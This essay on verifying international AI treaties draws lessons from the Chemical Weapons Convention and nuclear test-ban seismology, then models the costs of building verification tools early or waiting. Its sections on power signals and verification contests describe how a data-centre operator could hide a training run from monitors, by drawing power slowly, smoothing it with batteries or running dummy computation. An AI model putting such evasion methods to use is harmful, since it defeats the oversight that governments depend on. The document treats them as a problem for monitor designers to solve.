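The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines the weapons it bans by their purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Under this rule, known as the general-purpose criterion, a water company can legally store tonnes of chlorine, but an army cannot put chlorine in shells.

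Inspectors can't examine every toxic chemical, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules. The choice of chemicals was based on toxicity, past use in war and commercial value, according to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's authority for the convention. Plants that handle listed chemicals have to accept checks, as do some that make unlisted organic chemicals. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with little or no use except as weapons or ingredients for them.

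In March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly studied. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not include it. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, had considered such agents in 2011 but found no information they could verify.

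The ban already covered the use of any toxic chemical to poison people, so members had to change only the monitoring. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed new entries for Schedule 1, and Russia followed with its own. Russia later dropped a disputed group of chemicals from its proposal, and members approved both proposals in November 2019. These were the first changes to the schedules since 1997, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). Governments then had to declare any facilities that worked with the newly listed chemicals and open them to inspection.

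The change took 27 months from the attack and applied to every member without a separate ratification. The Additional Protocol took far longer and still binds only the states that choose to join it. The EU has also been slower with its compute threshold, although two poisonings and a death had made the chemical weapons threat much clearer.

The American, Canadian and Dutch proposal described whole families of molecules instead of naming a few. By one estimate in Kelle's study, it covered about 300 billion possible structures, not counting some variants, while Russia's equivalent entries covered seven. A broad entry is harder to evade with a small change to a molecule, but critics said it might also include substances that were not very toxic. Writers of a chip register face the same choice between naming products and describing their properties.

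Even the broad entries were soon incomplete. In August 2020, less than three months after they took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that combined features of the newly listed chemicals but was not on any list, although the general ban already covered it.

### Could inspectors verify an AI rule based on purpose?

An AI treaty could copy this design. It might include a general ban on training any model to help make weapons of mass destruction, and a separate list of chips and cluster sizes to guide inspections. Using a new kind of chip for forbidden training would then be illegal even if the chip was not on the list. New START had no such general rule, so Russia could argue that the treaty did not cover its nuclear torpedo.

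Inspectors would find it hard to show what an AI project is for. Chemical inspectors can start with the type of chemical, because a Schedule 1 agent has almost no innocent use. Few AI projects are so clear-cut. For example, training a model to write software can improve an office assistant, a hacking tool or an automated AI researcher.

Checking the amount of computation would help more. Suppose a company says it is training a translation model with 10 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. This takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. If power records suggest that the cluster performed 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 50 times as much, inspectors have good reason to ask what else it did. Failed runs might explain some of the difference. But this check would miss a small forbidden project, such as adapting an existing model to design pathogens, which might take very little computation.

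Inspectors could also look for written evidence of purpose, as they did in Baghdad. AI developers may leave better evidence than chemists do. In reinforcement learning, the scoring procedure shows exactly what the developer rewards, and a procedure that gave points for more lethal pathogens would be hard to explain away. But inspectors would need access to the procedure, and it would not settle the purpose of some models, such as one that finds software flaws, which could be used to protect programs or attack them.

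A rule about purpose also covers only some of the dangers. It suits deliberate misuse, but MIRI's researchers fear superintelligence even if its makers mean well, so their draft treaty defines it by what it could do. That definition should also go out of date slowly, but inspectors can apply it only by testing a finished model that they know exists. For routine work they would still need limits on chips and computation, and those limits would need regular revision.

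A purpose rule therefore seems more useful for investigating a suspicious project than for routine inspection, and even an investigation needs governments willing to press for it. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries formally questioned Russia about the Navalny poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer their questions. The convention lets members demand a challenge inspection, but none did, and Kelle doubts that an inspection could have established who was responsible.

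Part of the problem is that requesting such an inspection amounts to a public accusation. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting each side make a fixed number of visits a year to undeclared buildings of its choice, without giving a reason. A few visits to randomly chosen buildings would find little, but intelligence agencies could suggest where to go.

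## Earthquake sensors built before the nuclear test ban

Scientists built sensors for underground nuclear tests before governments agreed to limit the tests, whereas for missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons, governments mostly agreed on a rule and then improved the means of checking it. In 1960 the United States began a worldwide network of seismographs, instruments that record ground movements, 14 years before any treaty limited the size of underground tests and 36 years before one banned them.

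### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

In July 1958 scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could check a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that tests in the air or the sea would be easy to detect. A deep underground test releases no radioactive debris, so only seismic waves, vibrations that travel through the Earth, would reveal it. The scientists had data from just one such test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tonnes of TNT).

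Thousands of earthquakes a year shake the ground as strongly as a small nuclear bomb. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that the experts accepted only one way to tell earthquakes from explosions. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations. American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land, meant to identify the same share down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, perhaps 20 to 100 a year.

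New American tests that October produced weaker signals than expected. US officials now said that the planned network would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. American physicists also calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity might make its signal up to 300 times smaller.

When the experts met again in late 1959, they split along national lines, as Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes. From the same few explosions, they derived two formulas for the magnitude (M) of a test of Y kilotons:

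American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The American formula gives a one-kiloton test a seismic magnitude of 3.65, and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. The Americans therefore concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than such a test, while the Soviets said 3,000. Barth finds no evidence that either side argued in bad faith, since the limited data could support both conclusions. A formula for Nevada published in 1981 gives 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two magnitudes.

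### Vela and the worldwide network

In March 1959 a panel of American scientists recommended a large research effort in seismology, including modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing stations. The Defense Department's Vela programme carried this out. Government funding for the field rose more than 30-fold from about $0.7 million a year.

The network eventually had 123 stations. According to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, each station had six seismometers, an accurate clock and a built-in calibration signal, so that scientists could compare records from anywhere in the world. By 1967 Vela had contributed about $9 million, American institutions more than $2.7 million and foreign ones perhaps $6.5 million. Running the network cost less than $1 million a year.

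The sensor network let scientists locate three to five times as many earthquakes as before, and more precisely. The locations formed narrow belts along the edges of the Earth's plates, and the recordings showed which way the plates were moving. This became important evidence for plate tectonics. But the United States presented the network to host countries as basic seismology and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose, according to *Seismograph diplomacy*. Designers of AI verification tools could not copy this secrecy, because rivals will examine any device for a hidden purpose.

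The test that the experts had relied on in 1958 failed in practice, because background noise often hid the first movement. Seismologists found a better one in the early 1960s:

1. They measured the waves that had travelled through the Earth's interior.
2. They measured the slower waves that had spread along its surface.
3. They compared the two. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as an explosion's.

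About 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 and above were too deep or too far out at sea to be secret tests, and this comparison could identify the rest. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was close to zero.

### Three inspections or seven

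The negotiators of the early 1960s did not have this method, so they argued about how often inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious events. In 1960 the United States wanted 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union, and by February 1963 it had come down to seven, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union, which feared spying, offered two or three.

Vela's research had already narrowed the problem. By August 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union at magnitude 4.75 or above. Suppose there were 12 such earthquakes and the Soviet government hid three tests among them. If inspectors chose k of the 15 events at random, and could recognise a test site when they saw one, their chance of finding at least one test would be:

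1 − C(12, k) / C(15, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance is 52% with three inspections and 88% with seven. Seven would have been better, but a government that cheated under either limit would have run a serious risk of being caught. Daley points out that both limits reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

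In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to ban tests in the air, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. Within five weeks, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty with no provisions for verification. Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved a full ban even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

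### Measuring a 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials had considered 75 and 100 kilotons, and seismologists could have monitored either, but the defence secretary insisted on 150. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the most likely reason is that 150 would interfere least with American weapons development.

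Seismologists now had to measure the size of an explosion as well as detect it, and their formulas came mainly from tests in Nevada. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and transmits it well. Later measurements gave these formulas:

Nevada: M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Kazakhstan: M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

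A Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would therefore register about magnitude 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. In 1977 the US Air Force's advisers accepted that the estimates needed a correction, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested. With that correction, the same test would appear to be about 265 kilotons.

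Throughout the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violating the limit on nuclear test yields, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the apparent violations to yield estimates that neglected geology. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, supported them in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but so did about as many American tests when analysts measured them the same way, and random error could explain both results.

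Each side could have settled the matter by telling the other the true size of a few past tests. The 1974 treaty provided for this, but only after ratification, so the exchange did not happen until 1988. AI inspectors will also need to calibrate their tools, since a kilowatt-hour yields different amounts of computing on different chips. They could start with training runs of known size, without waiting for a treaty.

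In 1988 each government also let the other's scientists measure one of its tests on site. The Americans favoured lowering a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and timing how fast the shock wave crushed it. At the Nevada test, the cables reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit. The Soviet news agency reported that distant seismographs had measured 140, the planned size. The cable readings were within their stated 30% margin of error, but they hardly showed that the method was better. The method was also useless against secret tests, because someone had to install the cable beforehand. Still, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the joint experiments with leading to ratification in 1990.

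### A monitoring system for a treaty not in force

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts from both sides of the Cold War to design an international exchange of seismic data. The group kept working through years when nobody was negotiating a full ban, and ran trials of a worldwide system. By the time governments opened negotiations in 1994, it was preparing a trial with about 20 clusters of sensors and 30 single stations. The designers expected this network to detect smaller events than the much denser one proposed in 1958.

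The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. Its monitoring system is planned to have 321 stations, which detect waves in the ground, the sea and the air and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The stations recorded all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield of less than one kiloton and took place while the network was still incomplete. Seismic waves from the first test showed that there had been an explosion, and about two weeks later a station in Canada detected radioactive xenon, which indicated that the explosion was nuclear. No station detected radioactive xenon from the 2009 test.

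Inspectors could resolve that kind of doubt on the ground, but nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty is in force. According to Kommersant, 44 named states must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries nevertheless took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant. Funding shortages also threaten the monitoring, according to the Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

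### Why the sensors stayed useful

No change in bomb design made seismographs obsolete, whereas missiles with several warheads had made counting launchers obsolete. Any bomb exploded underground releases its energy almost at once and shakes the rock around it. Exploding it in a cavity can muffle the signal, but the cavity is hard to build. By 1965 the United States had spent more than $3.2 million on an experiment that needed a cavity for a test of only 0.1 kilotons, and it had not begun digging. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment thought nobody could hide a test above 10 kilotons this way, but it was much less confident about tests below one or two kilotons.

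Engineers could also replace one station without touching the others, and analysts could apply new methods to old recordings. On one Norwegian recording, a large earthquake seemed to have hidden a Soviet test of about half a kiloton. When analysts filtered out the low frequencies, the explosion stood out.

Scientific users helped keep the network running, but barely. The Defense Department stopped funding it after 1967, and by the mid-1970s three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit. The National Academies thought $860,000 a year would be enough to run it properly.

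Better sensors were not enough to bring agreement. By the late 1960s American monitoring met the standard the government had wanted in 1963, yet a full ban took almost 30 more years. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who wanted to keep testing exaggerated the uncertainties, and that the institutions judging verification opposed further limits. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so that study and this argument are not independent. But the history fits their argument, because governments moved towards a ban when the Cold War ended, not when the sensors became good enough. The decades of preparation probably helped at that point, since governments went from opening talks to adopting a treaty in under three years.

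### Does AI have an equally unavoidable signal?

Electric power is AI's closest equivalent to the seismic signal from a nuclear test. Every AI chip uses it and turns nearly all of it into heat, whoever made the chip and whatever program it runs. The 100,000 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's example would use about 34 gigawatt-hours in a 12-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. A 29-kiloton explosion, about twice the size of the Hiroshima bomb, releases roughly the same energy.

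Unlike a nuclear tester, an AI developer can use the energy slowly. Spread over a year, the same run would draw less than 4 megawatts on average. Efficiency gains would shrink the signal further. The table assumes that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year and that chips do 1.6 times as much computation per watt.

| Years from now | Energy for the same capability | Average power if the run takes a year |
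|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 gigawatt-hours | 3.8 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.5 gigawatt-hours | 170 kilowatts |
| 4 | 64 megawatt-hours | 7 kilowatts |

Seven kilowatts is about what seven American homes use. A one-kiloton explosion, by contrast, releases the same energy however clever its design.

Training is also hard to identify from power readings, because chips that serve customers use electricity too. Seismologists had a similar problem telling bombs from earthquakes, and they solved it by finding a difference that a bomb's designer could not easily remove. Training may have a recognisable pattern, because thousands of chips compute and exchange data in step, so their power use rises and falls together. But an operator could smooth out the pattern with batteries or by running meaningless extra computations.

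Chip manufacture is harder to disguise, because the few factories that make advanced chips take years to build and need equipment from a handful of suppliers. But inspectors at a factory learn only that a chip exists, perhaps years before anyone misuses it. Small gaps in the records would also matter. If factories had made 5 million chips and inspectors could not trace 2% of them, those 100,000 would be enough for the 12-day run.

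The two signals work better together, because a secret project on the scale of today's largest would have to hide both its chips and the electricity and cooling they need. That would be difficult even for a major power, though a smaller project could probably hide both. As seismic sensors improved, governments could detect smaller nuclear tests. AI sensors would have to improve just to keep up, because the models that a developer could train below any fixed detection limit will become more capable every year.

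Researchers could still copy Vela's most useful step, collecting good recordings before anyone needed them for a treaty. Companies could record the power use of data centres during known training runs and during ordinary customer service, and publish the results. Grid operators could also use the data to plan for sudden swings in demand. Analysts could then find out how often they confuse training with ordinary service, and how cheaply a data centre operator can fool them.

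## Building early or waiting: option value and lock-in

Recording a data centre's power use creates no lasting commitment, but putting a security processor into every new AI chip would cost far more and take years to undo. Two ideas from economics are useful in deciding how much of each to do now. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and it can be a reason to wait. Lock-in occurs when an early design persists because replacing it has become too costly, even though a better one exists.

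### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land when nobody yet knows what it is worth in its natural state. Suppose building would bring a certain benefit of 100 next year, while leaving the land alone would turn out to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal chances. An official who had to settle the matter today would leave it alone, because an average of 110 is better than 100. An official who could wait a year for the answer would keep the land if it was worth 180 and build if it was worth 40, for an average of 140. The option value is the difference, 30. If B is the benefit of building, N the uncertain benefit of nature and E an average over the possible outcomes:

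option value = E[max(B, N)] − max(B, E[N])

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices before deciding, and Dixit and Pindyck count that loss as part of the factory's cost. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the two theories are formally equivalent in their simplest versions.

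Delay has option value only if the future is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and waiting brings new information, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*. The last condition matters most for verification. A government can learn how companies train their models in 2030 just by waiting, but it will learn whether a network tap can detect cheating only if someone runs experiments. It therefore gains less from waiting if it doesn't fund research in the meantime.

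The theory can also favour acting at once. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a $2 billion policy to stop a pollutant whose future damage could be low or high. An ordinary calculation favours adopting the policy now by $0.5 billion, but if the government can wait ten years and find out how bad the damage is, waiting is better by about $0.09 billion. If the pollution clears half as fast, acting now is better by $0.16 billion, because the damage done in the meantime lasts longer. Greater uncertainty favours waiting. When Pindyck widened the range of possible damage around the same average, the advantage of waiting grew from about $0.09 billion to $0.51 billion.

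Both building AI verification tools early and waiting carry a risk of lock-in. Money spent on special chips cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait. But waiting could permanently lose a chance to limit dangerous AI, because nobody could check that the limit was being followed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, warns that neglecting verification can "lock states into equilibria that they dislike".

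### How an early choice becomes hard to change

In 1985, the economist Paul David gave the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. It spread with early typewriters, typists trained on it, and offices bought the machines their typists knew, so the layout survived long after typewriters had changed. Other economists dispute that any rival layout was clearly better.

W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how lock-in can happen when each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. Suppose a verification device is worth 8 to a data centre and a later device is worth 10. Each device's value rises by 1 for every data centre that already has it, because inspectors know how it works and spare parts are easier to find. Once three data centres have the first device, it is worth 11 to the fourth, so no data centre adopts the better device.

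David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described a related dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its effects to say how. By the time they know, change is slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that readers usually remember the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and making experts less dogmatic. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure.

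His remedies suggest treating research and installation differently. Engineers who abandon a prototype lose only the money they spent on it and keep what they learned. Once chips are installed and a treaty is written around them, companies, inspectors and governments have reasons to keep them.

### Three strategies compared

A simple model can show how much this difference might matter. Let p be the chance that governments reach a deal that needs a tool, and q the chance that the tool then fits the AI of the day. V is the value of sound verification, H the harm of false assurance and C the cost. Early building yields:

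p[qV − (1 − q)H] − C

False assurance occurs when a government holds back because its verification tools wrongly indicate that its rival is doing so too. A comparable mistake would have been for the United States to count Soviet silos by satellite in the 1970s without knowing that some missiles carried several warheads.

As an illustration, if p = 0.1, and V = 100, H = 40 and C = 1 in any common unit, building early breaks even when q is about 0.36. The table compares three strategies, assuming that a tool that isn't ready for a deal costs as much as one that is, but is worth nothing.

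| Strategy | Chance that the tool fits | Share of deals it is ready for | Cost | Net yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build one fixed design now | 40% | 100% | 1 | 0.60 |
| Wait and build later | 70% | 30% | 1 | 0.74 |
| Fund adaptable research now | 60% | 90% | 1.3 | 2.66 |

Waiting does slightly better than the fixed design because the better fit outweighs the missed deals. Adaptable research does much better than either because it has most of the advantages of both. A government could also reduce the cost of waiting by spending nothing until a deal was in sight. If it paid only in the 10% of cases that produced a deal, its expected cost would fall to 0.1 and waiting would yield 1.64. Economists call this saving option value. But even if waiting cost nothing, it would yield only 1.74, because the tools would still come too late for most deals.

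The order changes with the inputs:

| What changes | Fixed design now | Wait | Adaptable research now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 2.66 |
| The chance of a deal is 2% | −0.68 | −0.65 | −0.51 |
| False assurance does less harm (30) | 1.20 | 0.83 | 3.02 |
| False assurance does more harm (120) | −4.20 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Waiting is ready for 20% of deals | 0.60 | 0.16 | 2.66 |
| Waiting is ready for 70% of deals | 0.60 | 3.06 | 2.66 |
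| Adaptable tools fit only 40% of the time | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.14 |

The difference between a fixed design and waiting is too small to mean much, since their ranking reverses if H falls from 40 to below about 37. Adaptable research has a more robust lead, but waiting overtakes it if late tools would be ready for more than about 63% of deals, if H rises above about 111, or if adaptable tools fit less than about 45% of the time. If the chance of a deal is below about 3%, none of the strategies is worth its cost.

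The chance of fit, q, is the hardest input to estimate. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites a possible tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of training compute from better algorithms, better data and extra inference. Suppose a detector can catch a training run on 10,000 chips. After four years, a run that produced the same capability would need about 120 chips at the threefold yearly rate used in earlier examples, and only one at the tenfold rate. Scher and Thiergart consider preparation against superintelligent systems probably futile. In that case, q would be close to zero and every strategy would lose.

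The model also treats the chance of a deal as fixed, although good tools might raise it. If adaptable research raised that chance from 10% to 12%, the yield of the research would rise from 2.66 to 3.45. But V should count only what the tools add to ordinary inspections, so it is smaller if both sides would admit foreign inspectors anyway.

### How quickly governments could catch up

If work on the tools is delayed, they might be ready in time for 30% of deals or for 70%, depending on how long they take to build. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that broader coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. Devices outside the chips might need only several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years for adding a FlexHEG to existing chips or servers, and two to five for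 new chips, including the time to replace much of the old stock.

The one-year estimate for a crash programme assumes that some unsolved problems have solutions. This weakens the case for waiting, even though talks over a serious treaty could easily last a year. For example, Harack and colleagues would have rival governments jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where software could check private records without showing them to either side, but they acknowledge that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build one. If no one can, it would be better to find out before the negotiations than halfway through them.

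Their case for early work rests on flexibility as well as speed. They designed their proposals around four pessimistic assumptions: that distributed training will work with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. A tool that works under all four should also work under easier conditions. A system that can check one rule about a computation could often check another, so governments could start work on the system before settling the rule.

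Some preparation costs almost nothing. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI data centres beside advanced weapons or other military secrets, because inspectors may one day need to visit the data centres. Choosing a different site now is usually cheap and keeps the option of inspections open, whereas moving a data centre later would be expensive.

### What the Institute for Progress would build first

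According to IFP, some optimistic counts put the number of people in the world working on technical AI verification at barely 50. Even at $500,000 a year for each person and their equipment, the whole field would cost about $25 million a year, roughly the price of eight of the most advanced AI racks. In August 2026, no organisation was responsible for making sure the tools would be ready in time.

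IFP proposed that month that the US government start preparing, and set five criteria for choosing policies while the risks of automated AI research remain uncertain. A policy should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be small
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
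- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

The main proposal for verification is a consortium led by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI. The consortium would decide what the tools must be able to show and by when, pay engineers to build them, and advise diplomats on what is possible.

The consortium would also set up testbeds, because researchers need hardware they can tamper with and break. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. AI companies and data centre operators would donate much of the equipment.

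Prizes would come in two forms. Small ones would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as speeding up cryptographic proofs of AI work. An earlier competition, ZPrize, gave out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs and produced gains of up to 150-fold in one category. Even after a 150-fold gain, a proof that takes a million times as long as the original work would still take more than 6,000 times as long.

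The larger prize competition would work like a war game:

1. Governments and AI companies suggest agreements they might one day want.
2. Selected teams each get a small cluster, using less than a megawatt of power, and run real training or inference on it.
3. The teams sign mock agreements, such as a promise to do only inference, and install their own checks.
4. Prizes go to teams that break an agreement without being caught, or that prove another team broke one.

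IFP concedes that no contest could match the efforts of a major power's spies. But a contest would still give designers regular practice against people trying to cheat, which they now lack.

The last step is a pilot data centre that combines the tools in one working system. Intelligence agencies would then try to defeat that system. IFP would keep the pilot separate from the country's most secure AI data centre, because some verification devices give intruders extra ways in.

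Judged by the model, these investments are mostly cheap and adaptable, and none of them requires anyone to install anything. The pilot data centre carries the greatest risk of lock-in because it is meant to produce a complete design that others can copy. IFP expects to need several pilots, which would reduce the risk if they used different designs.

Deciding who should lead is harder. IFP acknowledges that American government involvement may make other countries trust the technology less, but considers speed more important. But in the model, raising the share of deals that the tools are ready for from 60% to 90% gains nothing if foreign distrust cuts the chance of a deal by a third. As a partial remedy, Harack and colleagues suggest that governments let researchers from all countries discuss the technical problems openly. Chinese engineers, for example, would have better reason to trust a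 design they had helped to attack.

### Four hazards of an early start

The first hazard is that negotiators will limit what they can measure instead of what they fear. Scher and Thiergart say that ideal coordination might let developers proceed only with an internationally approved safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They studied limits on training compute instead because the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support safety cases. If engineers spend the next five years perfecting ways to count computing operations, diplomats will find a compute limit much easier to sign than anything else.

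Some of this is unavoidable, since every enforceable rule needs something to measure. But a treaty can state its purpose broadly and put the measurements in an annex that officials can revise, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its schedules of chemicals. In IFP's competition, governments would also say what they want before engineers choose what to measure. One suggested mock agreement allows reinforcement learning only if it makes models safer. IFP says this rule may be impossible to verify, which would be useful to know before a negotiator proposed it. Even with better tools, governments could still leave a gap on purpose, as the United States did with multiple-warhead missiles in 1972.

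Hardware that nobody can update is a more literal kind of lock-in. Replacing the world's AI chips takes years, and the December 2026 cryptography findings show how a built-in function could fail sooner than its designers expected. The layout of a data centre can also cause lock-in. One proposal would wire chips into fixed groups too small for large training runs, but Harack and colleagues point out that such arrangements may be hard to change if governments later raise or lower the limit.

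One way to limit lock-in is to put the rules in software and the verification devices outside the AI chip. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival governments could make them together in older factories that are easier to inspect. Testing a prototype in a testbed doesn't commit anyone to its design. But in an emergency, governments would install whatever existed, and a prototype's weaknesses could end up in thousands of data centres. Engineers should therefore make the parts replaceable from the first version, even if this makes early prototypes slower to build.

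Institutions can lock in a method as effectively as hardware can. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a legal study of Collingridge's dilemma, describes how groups with an interest in a technology grow up around it and obstruct later attempts to control it. Verification would have such groups too, including the companies that sell the devices and the inspectors trained to use them. MTOPS stayed in use for years after it lost credibility, even without a manufacturer to lobby for it. IFP's consortium could also entrench a method, because it would set the goals, pay the engineers and help run the prizes.

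Competition is the best defence against lock-in. IFP wants separate research programmes at two other government agencies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation, and the prizes for cheating would reward people who discredit a favoured method. Governments could go further and let approval of each method lapse after, say, three years unless outside testers had tried and failed to defeat it. But they should keep the institutions running between negotiations. The test-ban seismologists were useful partly because they were still at work when talks began.

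The fourth hazard is misuse. A system that shows governments who is training which model could help them spy on companies and researchers. It could also let whoever runs it decide who may develop AI. Several proposals already point in these directions:

- IFP would have export officials keep a register of chip sales that also supports intelligence gathering.
- Harack and colleagues describe hardware that stays locked until a licensing authority has examined a developer's training plan.
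- Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives for universities and small companies to move their chips into large data centres. This would leave inspectors fewer places to visit, but it would also put more of the world's computing in the hands of a few operators.

Defenders of verification can reply that the alternatives may be worse. A government without narrow tools would have to send inspectors to read private records, or stop the work entirely. IFP fears that public pressure in a crisis could lead to a measure as blunt as a ban on AI data centres. Governments also have easier ways to spy on people than by monitoring power meters.

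This reply is convincing for tools that can reveal only a little, such as a power meter or a traffic cap. It is much weaker for a licence lock, because whoever can approve training can also refuse it to a competitor or a critic. Harack and colleagues note that the politics of a lock depend on whether the country under inspection or its rival physically controls the licensing system. Neither arrangement protects a small company from its own government. Legal limits on use would help, but a later government can change a law more easily than it can make a power meter record speech. The safest time to rule out misuse is therefore during design, when engineers decide what a device can do.

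### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Someone who doubts that rivals will ever agree could instead spend the money on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from major disruptions caused by AI. Unlike verification, resilience measures such as secure software and early warning of epidemics are useful even without a deal, and they don't need a rival's consent. In the model, spending 1.3 on resilience would beat adaptable verification research if its benefits exceeded 3.96, or about three times the cost. If the chance of a deal were 5% instead of 10%, the benefits would need to be only about one and a half times the cost.

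The spread of AI strengthens this argument. IFP estimates that Chinese models and models with freely available weights trail the best American ones by about eight months, and that AI's hacking abilities double roughly every five months. A verified limit on the leading developers would not remove capabilities that others had already copied. IFP therefore recommends a three-year national effort to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software, and $80 million a year for a system to detect new pathogens in travellers, wastewater and hospitals.

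Resilience also has limits. IFP expects AI to help biological attackers more than defenders, because attackers mainly need knowledge while defenders need factories, stockpiles and better building ventilation. It is also unclear how much resilience would protect a society against an AI system that its developers could no longer control. IFP treats the two kinds of spending as complements, since better defences would let AI become more capable before anyone had to slow it down. Better defences would also give governments more time to negotiate.

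At the current scale, verification work and the proposed pathogen system hardly compete for money. A test cluster for tens of millions of dollars costs no more than a year of the pathogen system, and a field of 50 people could not sensibly spend billions. The two would compete if governments considered installing verification devices everywhere. Kokotajlo's upper estimate for Plan A's first verification hardware is $10 billion, enough to fund the pathogen system for 125 years. It would be hard to justify spending that much on verification first unless a deal was close.
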